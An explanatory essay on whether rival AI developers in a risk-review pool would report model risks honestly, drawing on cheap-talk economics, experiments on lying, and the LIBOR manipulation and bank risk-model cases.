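Rival developers in a pool may not keep each other fully honest. Krishna and Morgan (1999) proved in *A Model of Expertise* that two experts who both know the truth exactly never reveal everything when they speak publicly, one after the other, to someone who then decides.

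If both experts want to pull the decision the same way, the more biased one adds nothing useful, and the decision-maker should listen only to the other. In one example, the experts' biases are 1/40 and 1/9. The outcome described with both experts has four categories, the widest covering 66% of the scale. With only the less biased expert, four categories are still possible, but the widest covers 40%. Even the more biased expert would agree beforehand to be left out.

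If C is about to release a similar model and wants lenient treatment for it, then C, like A, wants the pool to play down the risk. The pool therefore learns nothing new from C's support for A's low estimate.

Experts with opposite biases convey more. Krishna and Morgan found that consulting both always helps, provided they aren't both extremists. The published version, *A model of expertise* (2001), adds that an extended debate with rebuttals can bring out the whole truth. A and B have opposite biases, but B is about as extreme as a reporter can be, since no level of risk would make it favour A's release. Krishna and Morgan also found no benefit when an extremist speaks last, so if the pool hears B, it should probably hear B before A.

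An unbiased expert doesn't always help the decision-maker either. In *Sequential Communication*, Evans and Reiche studied a choice among three decisions, which for a pool might be full, limited or no release, with one biased and one unbiased expert. They found that having the experts speak publicly in turn is always best, but that the decision-maker sometimes gains by putting the unbiased expert first in order to silence it, and sometimes by replacing it with a second biased expert.

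The experts could also report at the same time, so that neither can react to the other. If two labs both want to understate a risk, the pool can then believe whichever estimate is higher. If C honestly reports 3%, A gains nothing by reporting 1%, and C likewise gains nothing by understating the risk if A is honest. *Multiple Referrals and Multidimensional Cheap Talk* (Battaglini, 1999) describes this rule, then explains why it isn't plausible.

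The trick depends on both labs knowing the risk exactly. Battaglini shows that it breaks down if there is even a tiny chance that an expert is mistaken. When A reports 1% and C reports 3%, C may then be wrong, so the pool's estimate will fall somewhere between the two. A can lower that estimate by understating the risk. The trick also fails if A and C agree beforehand to report 1%, since neither loses by doing so. Real labs would often disagree in good faith, and they already have a forum where they could make such an agreement.

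Battaglini's main result is more encouraging and concerns decisions that involve more than one question. His example is the 1977 debate on the Clean Air Act in the US House of Representatives. Car makers and environmentalists both knew more than the politicians, and they were biased about different things. The car makers talked almost entirely about jobs and the environmentalists about health, and the House still learned a good deal.

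Suppose the pool has to decide how long to delay A's release and how strict the security rules for all labs should be. A wants a shorter delay than the pool does but agrees with it about security. B agrees with the pool about the delay but wants looser security rules. The pool can then ask B about the delay and A about security, and neither has a reason to lie in its answer. According to Battaglini (2002), full honesty is usually possible however large the conflicts of interest are, as long as the experts' wishes differ from the decision-maker's in different directions. The arrangement also still works if the experts occasionally make mistakes and, in the standard case, if they make secret deals with each other.

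In the running example, however, A wants its release to be earlier and B wants it to be later, so their preferences lie on a single line, the one case that Battaglini's result excludes. In theory, a slight difference in direction would be enough for the result to apply, but the pool would have to know exactly what that difference was. His proof also lets the unknown quantities take any value, while a probability has to be between 0 and 1.

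All of these results except Evans and Reiche's assume that the rivals know what A knows. B and C have probably never tested A's model. They may know how models of that type generally behave, so they could catch a wildly implausible claim, but not a report of 0.9% in place of 3%.

### What labs say before a vote

If the labs vote on a release, the voting rule affects what they tell each other beforehand. Austen-Smith and Feddersen (2005), in *Deliberation, Preference Uncertainty and Voting Rules*, show this with a three-person jury, and their example also works for three labs. Half of all models are safe, and each lab has run one test, which gives either a reassuring result or a worrying one. Cautious labs want a release only if all three results are reassuring, and eager labs want a release if at least one is. Each lab knows only its own type. The labs announce their results and then vote.

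Suppose a release needs all three votes, and an eager lab has a worrying result. Its announcement changes the outcome only if the other two results are both reassuring and at least one of the other labs is cautious. In that case the eager lab wants the release, so it should lie and announce a reassuring result. Lying can't hurt it, because it can still vote no if the other two results turn out to be worrying.

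Lying is risky under majority rule because the other two labs might both be eager and have worrying results. The false announcement would then persuade them to release a model that all three tests had flagged, and the lab that lied couldn't stop them with its single vote. If tests are right 80% of the time and half of all labs are cautious, an eager lab with a worrying result has a 4% chance of gaining from a lie and a 13% chance of regretting it, so it tells the truth. If 70% of labs are cautious, it tells the truth only when tests are right at least 86% of the time.

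Austen-Smith and Feddersen (2006, *American Political Science Review*) prove a general theorem that a unanimity rule allows completely honest discussion only if everyone knows that all the members want the same thing. Majority rule can allow it when members are unsure of one another's preferences. In a pool of labs, requiring every lab's approval almost eliminates wrong releases if the labs report honestly, but it also gives them a reason to misreport. The theorem applies only to unprovable claims. If members can back up their reports with evidence, unanimity can do better than any other rule. The theorem also covers only complete honesty, and it remains open which rule gets more information from partly honest members.

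Majority rule wouldn't make A honest about its own model, because A can always decline to release it and everyone knows what A wants. The option to decline gives A a veto under any voting rule, so it can safely lie and withdraw later. The argument for majority rule fits better when the labs vote on something like a common testing standard and no one knows which of them are cautious. In that setting, Austen-Smith and Feddersen's reasoning also counts against requiring members to declare their biases before they debate, as conflict-of-interest rules usually do.

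Cheap talk is more reliable when a lab reports what it is willing to do. Dean gives the example of villagers who can hunt successfully only if everyone joins in. Similarly, suppose each of three labs gains 1 if all three pause and nothing otherwise, and that a lab that pauses loses a private amount between 0 and 1.25. Without talking, none of them pauses, because each expects to lose by joining a pause that fails. If they first announce "yes" or "no", each lab says "yes" when its loss from pausing would be below 1, and they pause if all three say "yes", which happens 51% of the time. No lab gains from a false "yes", because the others' pause is worth nothing unless it pauses too. But if a lab could get ahead by continuing while its rivals paused, every lab would say "yes", and the announcements would convey no information.

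## How often people lie when lying pays

The standard cheap talk model assumes that lab A will misreport its risk whenever it would benefit from doing so. In Kartik's version, A can be reluctant to lie, and how much the pool can learn from A depends on how strong that reluctance is. We can't work out the strength of that reluctance from theory, so economists have tried to measure it by paying volunteers to report something only they know.

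### Private die rolls

The most widely used test comes from *Lies in Disguise* (Fischbacher and Föllmi-Heusi, 2008). Students in Zurich rolled a die in private, then typed in the result. Reporting a 1 to 5 earned them that many Swiss francs (about $0.80 each), and reporting a 6 earned nothing. The researchers couldn't tell whether any one student had lied, but honest reports would fall evenly across the six numbers, at about 16.7% each. The 389 students who took the standard version for the first time reported the following:

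| Francs claimed | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of students | 6.4% | 7.2% | 11.6% | 12.6% | 27.2% | 35.0% |

Presumably nobody lies in order to earn nothing, so the 6.4% who claimed zero were honest. Honest people roll a 6 only one time in six, which means that about 6 × 6.4%, or 39%, of the students were honest. At most 22% lied as much as they could. (This is the 35% who claimed 5 francs, minus the 16.7% who would really have rolled a 5, scaled up because some of the determined liars rolled a 5 too.)

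More students than chance would predict also claimed 4 francs. Some of them must have lied, yet they could have claimed 5 francs at no risk. Fischbacher and Föllmi-Heusi suggest that these students wanted to keep thinking of themselves as honest, and that a 4 looks less suspicious than a 5. Reluctance to take the most money explains little of this, because 85% of 34 other students took the full 5 francs when they could choose a payment without rolling.

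The pattern barely changed when the researchers tripled the payments, or when they made it impossible to know who had reported what. It barely changed when the money a student didn't claim went to another participant, though with about 80 people in each group the researchers could have missed a modest effect. Experience mattered more. Among 111 people who took part twice, the share claiming 4 or 5 francs rose from 52% to 77%, and by the same arithmetic as before, only 27% were honest the second time.

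*Preferences for Truth-telling* (Abeler, Nosenzo and Raymond, 2019) pooled 90 studies of this kind, covering 44,390 people in 47 countries. On average, people gave up about three-quarters of what they could have gained by lying. If the most anyone can claim is $1, that means people took 62 cents on average, compared with the 50 cents they would typically have earned by reporting honestly and the $1 they would have earned by always claiming the maximum.

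The sums at stake ranged from a few cents to $50 and made almost no difference. People who reported repeatedly, up to 50 times, claimed slightly less than others, whereas in Zurich repeat participants claimed more. So it's unclear whether practice makes people more dishonest. About half of the participants were students, and the others included nuns, children and bankers.

### Why people hold back

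People might hold back from lying because it feels wrong, because they don't want to look like liars, or because they think others are honest and want to fit in. Abeler and colleagues ran new experiments with more than 1,600 people to distinguish between these explanations.

In one experiment, people drew privately from an urn that held winning and losing outcomes. When the chance of a winning draw rose from 10% to 60%, the share of people who lied about a losing draw rose by almost 30 percentage points. A desire to seem honest would explain this increase better than a dislike of lying alone, because a claim to have won is easier to believe when most people win.

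In another experiment, a computer made the draw, so the researchers could look up the truth afterwards. People lied less, even though the researchers had taken steps to assure them they couldn't be punished. A third experiment shifted participants' beliefs about other people's honesty by more than 20 percentage points, but their own behaviour stayed the same, which is evidence against the wish to fit in as an explanation.

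Only two of the explanations that Abeler and colleagues considered passed all the tests, and both combine a wish to be honest with a wish to seem honest. In a simple version that fits the data well, a liar feels a fixed amount of discomfort, plus an amount that grows with the probability that someone who gives that report is lying.

The urn experiment suggests that wanting to seem honest will hardly restrain a developer in the pool if most models are low-risk. In the earlier example, 80 of every 100 models carry a risk of 0.5%, so a false report of 0.5% from A would attract little suspicion. The same lie would be more embarrassing in an industry where most models were dangerous. The computer experiment is more encouraging because it suggests that people misreport less when someone can compare their claim with the facts. B and C could check A's test results this way, but not its estimate of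 the chance of catastrophe.

### Lying to someone who acts on the report

The pool would use A's report to decide on A's release, whereas nobody has to make a decision based on a reported die roll. Gneezy's *Deception* (2005) introduced a game that is closer to the pool. One player knows which of two situations is true and tells a second player, truthfully or not. The second player then makes a choice that determines what both earn.

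*Deception* (Battigalli, Charness and Dufwenberg, 2013) reports that Gneezy's players lied mainly when they gained a lot or when the lie cost the other player little. A fixed distaste for lying can't explain this, because it wouldn't vary with the other player's loss. Gneezy proposes that people are selfish but care about the harm they think they cause, so they lie more readily to someone wealthier, such as an employer or an insurer.

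If this holds for A's staff, the size of the harm should restrain them, since releasing a model with a 3% risk causes the world an average loss of 292 in the running example. But that loss is spread over billions of strangers and will probably never happen, while the liars in Gneezy's study took a known sum from one other person. A's report goes to B and C, which are wealthy rivals. Other evidence that harm to others restrains lying is weaker than Gneezy's. Abeler and colleagues found almost a dozen die-roll studies in which the money came from another participant, and people behaved much as they did when it came from the researchers.

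Cai and Wang (2003), in *Overcommunication and Bounded Rationality in Strategic Information Transmission Games*, tested Crawford and Sobel's theory directly. A sender saw a secret number (1, 3, 5, 7 or 9) and sent a message about it to a receiver, who then picked a number from 1 to 9. The receiver earned most by matching the secret number, and the sender earned most when the pick exceeded it by a fixed amount known to both players, called the sender's bias. Ninety-two people, mostly UCLA undergraduates, played 20 to 31 rounds, and no pair met twice.

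The table compares the results with the most informative outcome the theory allows. A correlation of 1 means the messages tracked the secret number perfectly, and 0 means they were unrelated to it.

| Sender's bias | Number–message correlation, theory | Number–message correlation, actual | Receiver's average points, theory | Receiver's average points, actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.92 | 110.0 | 101.8 |
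| 1.2 | 0.75 | 0.90 | 95.4 | 93.5 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.73 | 87.4 | 83.7 |
| 4 | 0 | 0.39 | 71.6 | 65.8 |

Messages became less informative as the bias grew, as Crawford and Sobel predicted. But at every bias except the smallest, senders revealed more than the theory allows, a pattern economists call overcommunication. Receivers also trusted the messages more than they should have. Hsieh and Wang (2016), in *Cheap Talk Games*, found similar behaviour among Taiwanese participants.

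The extra honesty didn't help the receivers. With a bias of 4, a receiver who ignored every message and always picked 5 would have averaged 71.6 points, while the real receivers averaged 65.8. The messages did contain useful information. When a sender with this bias reported a 5, the secret number was 1 in 44% of cases and averaged 3.25. A receiver who knew this and picked 3 would have averaged about 80 points on those messages, against about 70 for believing them and picking 5.

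To use a shaded report, a receiver has to know how much senders typically shade. Cai and Wang's players learned the true number after every round, yet their play did not clearly improve over 31 rounds. A pool would judge a handful of releases a year and would almost never find out the true risk, so it would have much less chance to learn.

Cai and Wang attribute overcommunication to players who don't think many steps ahead. Some senders always told the truth, and some receivers always believed the message. Slightly more strategic senders asked for exactly what they wanted, and slightly more strategic receivers subtracted the bias from the message. About three-quarters of the players fit one of these types or a more sophisticated one. If this explanation is right, overcommunication should be weaker among people whose job is to plan a company's dealings with rivals and regulators.

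Honesty may also fade when senders compete. In *Competition, preference uncertainty, and jamming* (Minozzi and Woon, 2016), two senders with private preferences sent messages to one receiver at the same time. The senders consistently exaggerated, and did so more as the experiment went on, and communication broke down. This closely resembles A and B arguing before a pool about A's model, except that the pool would have a good idea of what each of them wants.

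### Groups and professions

A team would write A's report, and teams seem to lie more than individuals do. Kocher, Schudy and Spantig (2016), in *I Lie?*, studied 273 participants in Munich. Each watched a video of a die roll, typed in a number, and could earn up to 10 euros under the same kind of payoffs as in Zurich. The computer recorded which video each person saw, so the researchers knew who lied.

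In the first round everyone worked alone, and between 31% and 41% lied. In the second round, some people worked alone again, and 61.5% of them lied. The others joined anonymous groups of three, who all saw the same roll and could chat online for up to five minutes before each member privately entered a number. In one version, members earned money only if all three entered the same number, and 89.7% of the groups lied. In the other, each member's pay depended only on their own entry, and 86.3% of members still lied, so the desire to help teammates can't be the main reason.

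The version with shared pay is especially relevant to a corporate report, because any member could have blocked the lie by entering the true number. All three members lied in 35 of the 39 groups, compared with about 9 expected if people had lied as often in groups as they did alone. In the other four groups all three were honest, so nobody blocked a lie by the others. Most groups whose members had all been honest in the first round also lied, though some of those members had rolled a 5 in that round and had no reason to lie.

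Kocher and colleagues had research assistants read the chats. In 40 of the 78 groups someone argued for lying, mostly by pointing to the money, and in 19 someone argued for honesty. Talking also led members to expect far more lying from the participants in the earlier Zurich experiment than they had at the start, a much larger shift than among people who had worked alone.

Groups lied less when someone argued for honesty. This might mean that the argument worked, or only that such arguments are more common in honest groups. The lawyers who review A's report could make that argument, but nobody in the Munich experiment had that job. Kocher and colleagues propose testing reminders of the rules next. They also point out that their experiment had no fine for lying and that their groups, unlike companies, had no hierarchy.

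An employer's culture could matter as well. Cohn, Fehr and Maréchal (2014), in *Business culture and dishonesty in the banking industry*, recruited 128 employees of a large international bank and 80 from other banks. Half answered questions about their jobs, such as how long they had worked in banking, and half answered questions about their leisure time. They then tossed coins in private and reported the results, and could gain up to $200 by lying. Those asked about their leisure time were honest on average, while those asked about their jobs were significantly less honest. The same questions had no such effect on 133 employees in other industries.

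Michel Maréchal says in Scientific American's *Banking Culture Primes People to Cheat* that either the business culture makes employees more dishonest or dishonest people choose to work in banking. These explanations are hard to tell apart from outside, but the experiment points to culture because the bankers were honest until they thought about work.

Cohn and colleagues warn that their sample of the industry wasn't random, and that their result doesn't mean bankers are generally dishonest. Rahwan, Yoeli and Fasolo (2019) looked for the effect more widely and did not find it. These studies therefore don't establish that working for a company makes people lie, or that staff at an AI lab would behave like either the bankers or the other employees. If professional norms do matter, lab staff who see careful risk assessment as part of the job might report more honestly at work than outside it.

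### From a die roll to a corporate risk report

The finding that people give up three-quarters of the possible gain from lying doesn't carry over to a go/no-go decision. A student who claims 4 francs when 5 were available loses a franc by not claiming the full amount. But if Lab A believes the risk is 3% and the pool's limit is 1%, reporting 0.9% gets the release approved just as surely as reporting zero, and looks more believable. The relevant figure is therefore the share of people who won't lie at all.

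In the earlier example where the pool blocked every release, 50 of 100 models carried a risk of 0.5%, 40 a risk of 3% and 10 a risk of 10%, and every lab with a 3% risk asked for approval. Suppose that 39% of the labs with a 3% risk were honest, the same share as among the students in Zurich. The models put forward for release would then carry an average risk of 1.3%, and the pool would still have to block them all. It could start approving releases only if about 69% of those labs were honest, a far higher share than among the Munich groups.

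Risk estimates are also easier to shade than die rolls. Every participant in these experiments knew when they were lying, because they knew the true number or at least had a clear signal of it. A's 3% might be the product of several judgements, such as the chance that someone tries to misuse the model, the chance that its safeguards fail and the chance that the harm then spreads. If three teams each lower their own figure by a third, the estimate falls from 3% to 0.9%, and each team could defend its figure as reasonable. The Zurich students who claimed 4 francs seem to have wanted to profit and still feel honest, and lowering the estimate in this way would let A's staff do both. The die-roll studies don't measure how far people go when they can bend a judgement like this.

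The largest difference between the pooled studies and A's decision is the stakes. A's release is worth $8 billion more than waiting, which is 160 million times the largest sum in the studies. Abeler and colleagues estimated the effect of an extra dollar in two ways, and one estimate showed people lying very slightly less as the stakes rose while the other showed them lying very slightly more. If the second trend continued in a straight line, everyone would lie as much as possible once about $255 was at stake. Neither trend is much of a guide to stakes so far beyond the data.

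The $8 billion would go to the company, not to whoever writes the report. But if, say, 4,000 employees owned a tenth of the company, the release would be worth an average of $200,000 to each of them. An employee who refused to skew the estimate might also lose their job or their colleagues' goodwill, a risk the volunteers in these experiments did not face.

A company's managers can also choose who writes the report, whereas the researchers tested whoever turned up. Managers can pick someone who shares their view of the risk, or move a stubborn author to other work. If 39% of people would never distort an estimate, a manager who approached three people at random would have a 94% chance of finding at least one who might.

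However, a false corporate report has witnesses. A's staff know who changed which figure, they may keep the drafts, and some of them will eventually leave for B or C. An employee who loses the argument inside the company can still go to a regulator or a journalist. The students in the Munich groups never learned one another's names and had no further dealings after about an hour, and an honest student could only type in the true number.

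## How banks misreported LIBOR and their own credit risk

The case of LIBOR, the London Interbank Offered Rate, is one of the best records of what competing firms do when they pool estimates that outsiders can't easily check, because the stakes were high and investigators later read the banks' messages. The banks that set the rate could gain hundreds of thousands of dollars from one false estimate, while nobody in the pooled die-roll studies could gain more than $50 by lying.

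LIBOR was a daily benchmark for the interest rate large banks paid to borrow from one another without collateral. A company's loan might charge LIBOR plus 2%, so its interest rate rose and fell with the benchmark. *The Wheatley Review of LIBOR* (HM Treasury, 2012), the British government's inquiry into reforming the rate, put the value of contracts tied to it at $300 trillion or more.

### How the estimates became one rate

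LIBOR panels had between 6 and 18 banks. Every working day, each bank stated the rate at which it thought it could borrow just before 11 a.m. It did not have to borrow anything at that rate. Thomson Reuters, which did the calculation for the British Bankers' Association, discarded roughly the highest and lowest quarters of the answers and averaged the rest. It then published the average along with each bank's answer.

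A false report can change the average even when the highest and lowest answers are discarded. Suppose 16 banks could honestly borrow at 5.01%, 5.02% and so on up to 5.16%. Discarding the four lowest and four highest answers leaves 5.05% to 5.12%, which average 5.085%. If the bank at 5.16% instead reports 4.90%, Thomson Reuters discards that answer as one of the four lowest. The 5.04% answer is then included, and 5.12% is discarded as one of the four highest. The average falls to 5.075%, a drop of 0.01 percentage points, which traders call a basis point.

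The table shows what happens if more of the banks with the highest costs join in, all reporting 4.90%.

| Banks reporting 4.90% | Published average | Fall in basis points |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.085% | – |
| 1 | 5.075% | 1 |
| 2 | 5.065% | 2 |
| 4 | 5.045% | 4 |
| 5 | 5.0225% | 6.25 |
| 8 | 4.9625% | 12.25 |

If no more than four banks lie, a bigger lie has no extra effect, because Thomson Reuters discards all the false answers. If a fifth bank lies, one false answer enters the average. If the five banks reported 4.00% instead of 4.90%, the average would fall by 17.5 basis points. If all 16 banks shaded their answers by the same amount, discarding the extremes would not reduce the error.

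McGraw Hill's *The LIBOR scandal*, a textbook case study, says that a single bank could probably move the rate by only a basis point or two. That was enough to make misreporting worthwhile, because a bank that owes three months of LIBOR interest on $10 billion saves $250,000 if the rate is 1 basis point lower on the day the payment is set.

### Trading profits and reputations

Banks misreported their borrowing rates for two reasons. Some held contracts tied to LIBOR, and their traders wanted it higher or lower depending on the contract. Once the financial crisis began in 2007, a bank that admitted it had to pay more to borrow looked as if it might fail, so every bank had a reason to report a low rate.

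The traders' requests were often casual. *Essays on Libor Manipulation* (Youle, 2014) quotes a February 2006 message in which a Barclays trader in New York asked the colleague who submitted the three-month rate to keep it low for the next three settings and then "go crazy" with raising it. Barclays traders had made such requests since at least 2005. The British regulator also found that the Swiss bank UBS had made more than 1,000 inappropriate submissions on its own, according to *A Mechanism for LIBOR* (Coulter, Shapiro and Zimmerman, 2017).

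Youle and Connan Snider looked for the traders' influence in the published answers. In the example above, a bank that wants a lower average gains nothing by reporting less than 5.04%, the fourth-lowest answer among the other 15 banks, and going lower makes it easier to catch. False answers should therefore cluster around that point, or around the fourth-highest answer when banks want the rate to rise. Snider and Youle found far more clustering than they estimated would occur if each bank's borrowing costs had merely moved with those of similar banks. Their test can detect the practice only if it is common, so they doubt that a few rogue traders were responsible. Lab A's 0.9%, just under the pool's 1% limit, follows the same logic of going no lower than necessary.

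Barclays also lowered its submissions because it worried about its image. In early September 2007 it submitted higher rates than every other bank for several loan lengths, and a Bloomberg column asked what the money markets knew about Barclays. Senior managers told the staff who submitted the rates to avoid drawing attention. On 29 November, those staff believed the correct rate for one loan length was 5.50%, which was 20 basis points above the other banks, but they submitted 5.30% after a phone call with managers. One of the managers then called the British Bankers' Association to say that the panel banks, including Barclays, were submitting rates that were too low.

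Barclays' staff thought that other banks were lying about their borrowing costs and that the market would punish Barclays for being honest. An AI developer that expected its rivals to understate their risks could easily reason the same way.

This motive persisted after the worst of the crisis. In May 2010, a senior executive at Société Générale complained that the French bank's submissions were higher than other banks' and told a manager to lower them, according to US court documents described in *Motives and Consequences of Libor Strategic Reporting* (Bonaldi, 2023).

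### How far off the rate was

Nobody recorded what honest LIBOR submissions would have been, so economists have had to estimate them. One method compares LIBOR with other measures of what banks were paying to borrow. Kuo, Skeie and Vickery used banks' bids for loans from the Federal Reserve and rates inferred from payments between banks. According to Youle, they found that LIBOR was 10 to 30 basis points below these measures just after the investment banks Bear Stearns and Lehman Brothers collapsed in 2008, with no clear gap at other times. LIBOR was at one point about 200 basis points below a rate that brokers reported for dollar deposits. But the markets for such loans had almost stopped working, and many normal relationships between interest rates broke down at the same time, so these gaps don't prove that anyone lied.

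Bonaldi avoids this problem by using only the answers of the 16 banks on the dollar panel, from September 2007 to the end of 2010. He assumes that the banks faced the same borrowing cost on average over time, and that each bank's daily deviations from that average had the same mean and median. Honest answers would have fit both assumptions, so he uses the ways the real answers departed from them to estimate how much each motive affected each bank. He concludes that in the aftermath of Lehman's collapse, LIBOR would have been at least 25 basis points higher on average if the banks had been honest, and that they understated their costs mainly to look healthy. The size of this estimate depends on the assumption that the banks' costs were equal on average, which is hard to accept because some banks came much closer to failing than others during this period. When he dropped that assumption, he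 still found that reputation mattered more than trading profits, but he could not estimate what an honest LIBOR would have been.

Youle's method measures only the trading motive, and Coulter and colleagues report that it gives a smaller distortion of 8 basis points between 2007 and 2009. Even an error of that size on $300 trillion of contracts shifts $240 billion a year from one side to the other, although many firms held contracts on both sides and would have offset losses on some with gains on others.

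The studies also disagree about the years before the crisis. Bonaldi finds no evidence of manipulation before September 2007, while *Financial Market Misconduct and Public Enforcement*, which covers 2001 to 2012, finds signs of both motives. Messages at Barclays show that traders were asking for favourable submissions by 2005. Bonaldi's result is compatible with these messages, because if traders wanted the rate up one week and down the next, the effects would mostly cancel out in an average.

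### Fines and overturned convictions

*Leaving LIBOR* (Romero, 2018) reports that banks were fined more than $9 billion in total and that more than 20 people faced criminal charges. Deutsche Bank paid the most, $3.5 billion, and UBS paid $1.5 billion. Barclays settled early, in June 2012, for £59.5 million in Britain and $360 million in the United States. The British regulator found that Barclays had no specific controls on its submissions until December 2009, and that its compliance department had failed to deal properly with the problem all three times colleagues raised it.

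Fear of being caught seems to have been enough to stop the manipulation. *Financial Market Misconduct and Public Enforcement* finds stronger evidence of manipulation for the banks that regulators later punished, and no evidence for any bank after the investigations began in 2010, two years before the first large fines.

Convicting individuals was much harder. In 2018 an American jury convicted Matthew Connolly and Gavin Black, two former Deutsche Bank traders, of fraud, but a federal appeals court reversed the convictions in January 2022. The government had shown that traders influenced the bank's submissions, but it had no evidence that the bank could not have borrowed at the rates it submitted, according to Justia's *United States v. Connolly, No. 19-3806 (2d Cir. 2022)*. The banks were answering a hypothetical question, as A&O Shearman's *Second Circuit Reverses Conviction Of Two Traders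 Accused Of LIBOR Rigging Scheme* (2022) points out, so no actual loan could prove an answer wrong. Savarese, Anders and colleagues note in *Second Circuit Reverses LIBOR Convictions* that the Department of Justice had used the same theory of liability to extract billions of dollars from banks before any court could test it.

British convictions were also overturned. In 2015 a jury convicted Tom Hayes, a former UBS trader, of conspiracy to defraud, and he was sentenced to 14 years, cut to 11 on appeal. Carlo Palombo, a former Barclays trader, received four years in 2019 over EURIBOR, the equivalent benchmark for euros. The UK Supreme Court quashed both convictions on 23 July 2025 in *R (Respondent) v Hayes (Appellant); R (Respondent) v Palombo (Appellant)* (2025). Hayes had admitted trying to get submitters to choose rates that suited his trades, but said he only wanted rates within the range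 at which the bank could really borrow. The trial judge told the jury that a submission could not be honest if commercial advantage had played any part in it. The Supreme Court held that the jury should have decided whether it was honest, and that a submission was an opinion, which was false only if the submitter did not genuinely hold it.

The court also said there was "ample evidence" on which a properly directed jury could have convicted Hayes. Prosecutors decided not to seek a retrial, according to LexisNexis' *UK Supreme Court quashes Hayes and Palombo LIBOR/Euribor convictions for jury misdirection* (2025). Maia Cohen-Lask, writing in New Law Journal, expects the ruling to help others overturn similar convictions.

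Such cases are difficult because a bank may be able to borrow at a range of rates. Suppose a bank in the 16-bank example could have borrowed at anything from 5.08% to 5.14% and would normally have submitted 5.12%. If it submits 5.08% to please a trader, the average falls by half a basis point and the bank saves $125,000 on its $10 billion contract, yet it could still have borrowed at the rate it submitted. The Barclays call of November 2007 is different because staff named a rate they believed was accurate and then submitted a lower one. A prosecutor can probably prove such a lie only if the people involved discuss it. The range of defensible answers is far wider for a lab's estimate of catastrophic risk than for a bank's borrowing rate.

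### Repairing the rate and then replacing it

The Wheatley Review, an inquiry by the senior British regulator Martin Wheatley, led to a series of reforms. Wheatley wanted to keep LIBOR, because replacing it quickly might have destabilised markets and set off lawsuits over existing contracts. His main idea was that banks should use their actual loans to justify the rates they submitted. They would also keep records of those loans, hire outside auditors, and seat the people who submitted rates away from the traders. Many currencies and loan lengths had too few loans to check the submitted rates against, so the review proposed cutting the number of published rates from 150 to 20.

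The Wheatley Review also recommended that the British Bankers' Association wait at least three months before publishing each bank's submission. A bank would then have less reason to make itself look healthy, and its rivals could not use its submission to work out how to move the average. But some of the people Wheatley consulted doubted that a short delay would remove the incentive to look healthy, and Youle warned that hiding the submissions could make the traders' manipulation worse, because outsiders would find it harder to spot. A pool of labs would face the same choice. Publishing a lab's risk estimate gives the lab a reason to worry about its share price, while keeping the estimate secret means that fewer people can notice if it is implausible.

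Wheatley considered two other ways to combine the answers and rejected both. One was the median, the midpoint of the ranked answers. In the example, one liar lowers the median by 1 basis point, the same as before, but five liars can lower it by only 5, however extreme their answers. Several economists favour the median for this reason, and Youle's estimates suggest that it would have cut manipulation substantially. Wheatley objected that without averaging, one bank's answer could sometimes move the result further. The other was to pick one answer at random from the middle half, so that no bank could count on its lie having an effect, but LIBOR would then have jumped about from day to day.

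Parliament made it a crime to knowingly or recklessly make a false or misleading statement in the setting of a benchmark. This gave the financial regulator a law specific to benchmarks, whereas earlier prosecutors had relied on general fraud law. But prosecutors would still have to show that a statement was false or misleading, which the earlier cases had failed to do.

Loans were hard to use as evidence because banks were making few of them. On some days in 2012, according to Coulter and colleagues, no bank borrowed dollars for one month or for six months. Wheatley also noted that banks can manipulate a rate based on real loans by making a few at odd prices. Panel members still had to rely on judgement and bear the legal risk of being wrong, so many wanted to leave. In 2017, according to the finance blog Money and Banking, the head of the British regulator, the Financial Conduct Authority,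 announced that it would stop compelling them to take part after 2021. The last main dollar rates ended in June 2023.

In the United States, the Secured Overnight Financing Rate (SOFR) replaced LIBOR. The Federal Reserve Bank of New York calculates it from actual overnight loans backed by US government bonds, and banks make enough of these loans every day that the rate doesn't depend on estimates. But a lender who holds government bonds as security has little reason to worry about whether the borrower might fail, so SOFR doesn't measure how risky banks are, which LIBOR was partly meant to do. Regulators got a reliable rate by measuring something easier, and a pool of AI developers would do much the same if it replaced estimates of catastrophic risk with test scores.

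### Making banks bet on their answers

Coulter, Shapiro and Zimmerman proposed a way to keep LIBOR and deter banks from lying. The administrator would calculate the rate from banks' real loans, then ask every bank for the lowest rate at which it would lend to each of the others. These stated rates would not be used to calculate LIBOR, so traders would have no reason to distort them, and the administrator could judge the loans against them.

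A lottery gives banks a reason to state their true rates. The administrator draws a rate at random, and if any banks have said they would lend to, say, Barclays at that rate or less, it picks one of them to make the loan at the rate drawn. The loan goes to the administrator, which repays it only if Barclays would have repaid. Suppose a bank would break even on a loan to Barclays at 5.00%. If it says 5.20% and the draw is 5.10%, it misses the chance to make a profitable loan. If it says 4.80% and the draw is 4.90%, it may have to lend at a loss. Since its answer affects whether it lends but not the rate it receives, it does best by saying 5.00%.

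The administrator then compares each bank's real loans with the rates that other banks stated, possibly combined with the rates on other banks' real loans, and fines the bank by an amount that rises with the square of the gap. Some manipulation would remain. In the model, it shifts LIBOR by

R ÷ (nT(δ + a))

Here R is the banks' average stake in a higher LIBOR, n is the number of banks, T is the number of loans each makes, δ measures how costly it is to borrow at an unnatural rate, and a measures the severity of the fine. The distortion halves when δ + a doubles. In the model, stakes are as likely to favour a low rate as a high one, so the errors cancel out over time.

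The proposal assumes that the banks all know one another's market rates, which is only partly true. It leaves out banks' wish to look financially healthy, on the grounds that delayed publication has weakened this motive, although it was the larger one in Bonaldi's estimates. Banks could still collude, but the mechanism makes this harder.

Coulter and colleagues found that the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves mechanism, a standard method of charging participants so that they do best by reporting honestly, doesn't work for LIBOR. It fails when each party has two pieces of private information, and a bank privately knows both its borrowing cost and its stake in LIBOR. Lab A is in the same position, since it knows both its own estimate of the risk and what the release is worth to it.

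The lottery works because a bank that misjudges a borrower loses money within months. B's equivalent would be a stake in A's model that became worthless in a catastrophe. But the stake would almost always pay off whether the risk was 0.5% or 3%, and if a catastrophe did happen, it would harm B more than losing the stake.

### Risk models that decide how much capital a bank needs

Banks' estimates of the risk in their own loans and trades matter more to them than LIBOR did. These estimates also resemble lab A's report more closely, because a regulator uses them to decide what the bank may do. Regulators require banks to fund part of their business with shareholders' money, called capital, so that shareholders absorb losses first. International rules that took effect in the late 2000s let large banks estimate the riskiness of their loans with their own models. Capital is expensive for banks,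 and a bank that reported lower risk needed less of it.

In the working paper *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation*, Markus Behn, Rainer Haselmann and Vikrant Vig studied how these rules affected German banks. The banks moved their loans to the new system in stages, so the economists could compare loans under the old and new rules at the same time. The banks' models underestimated default rates by 0.5 to 1 percentage points. Loans made under the new rules defaulted more often than the others, although the banks had rated them less risky when calculating their capital requirements.

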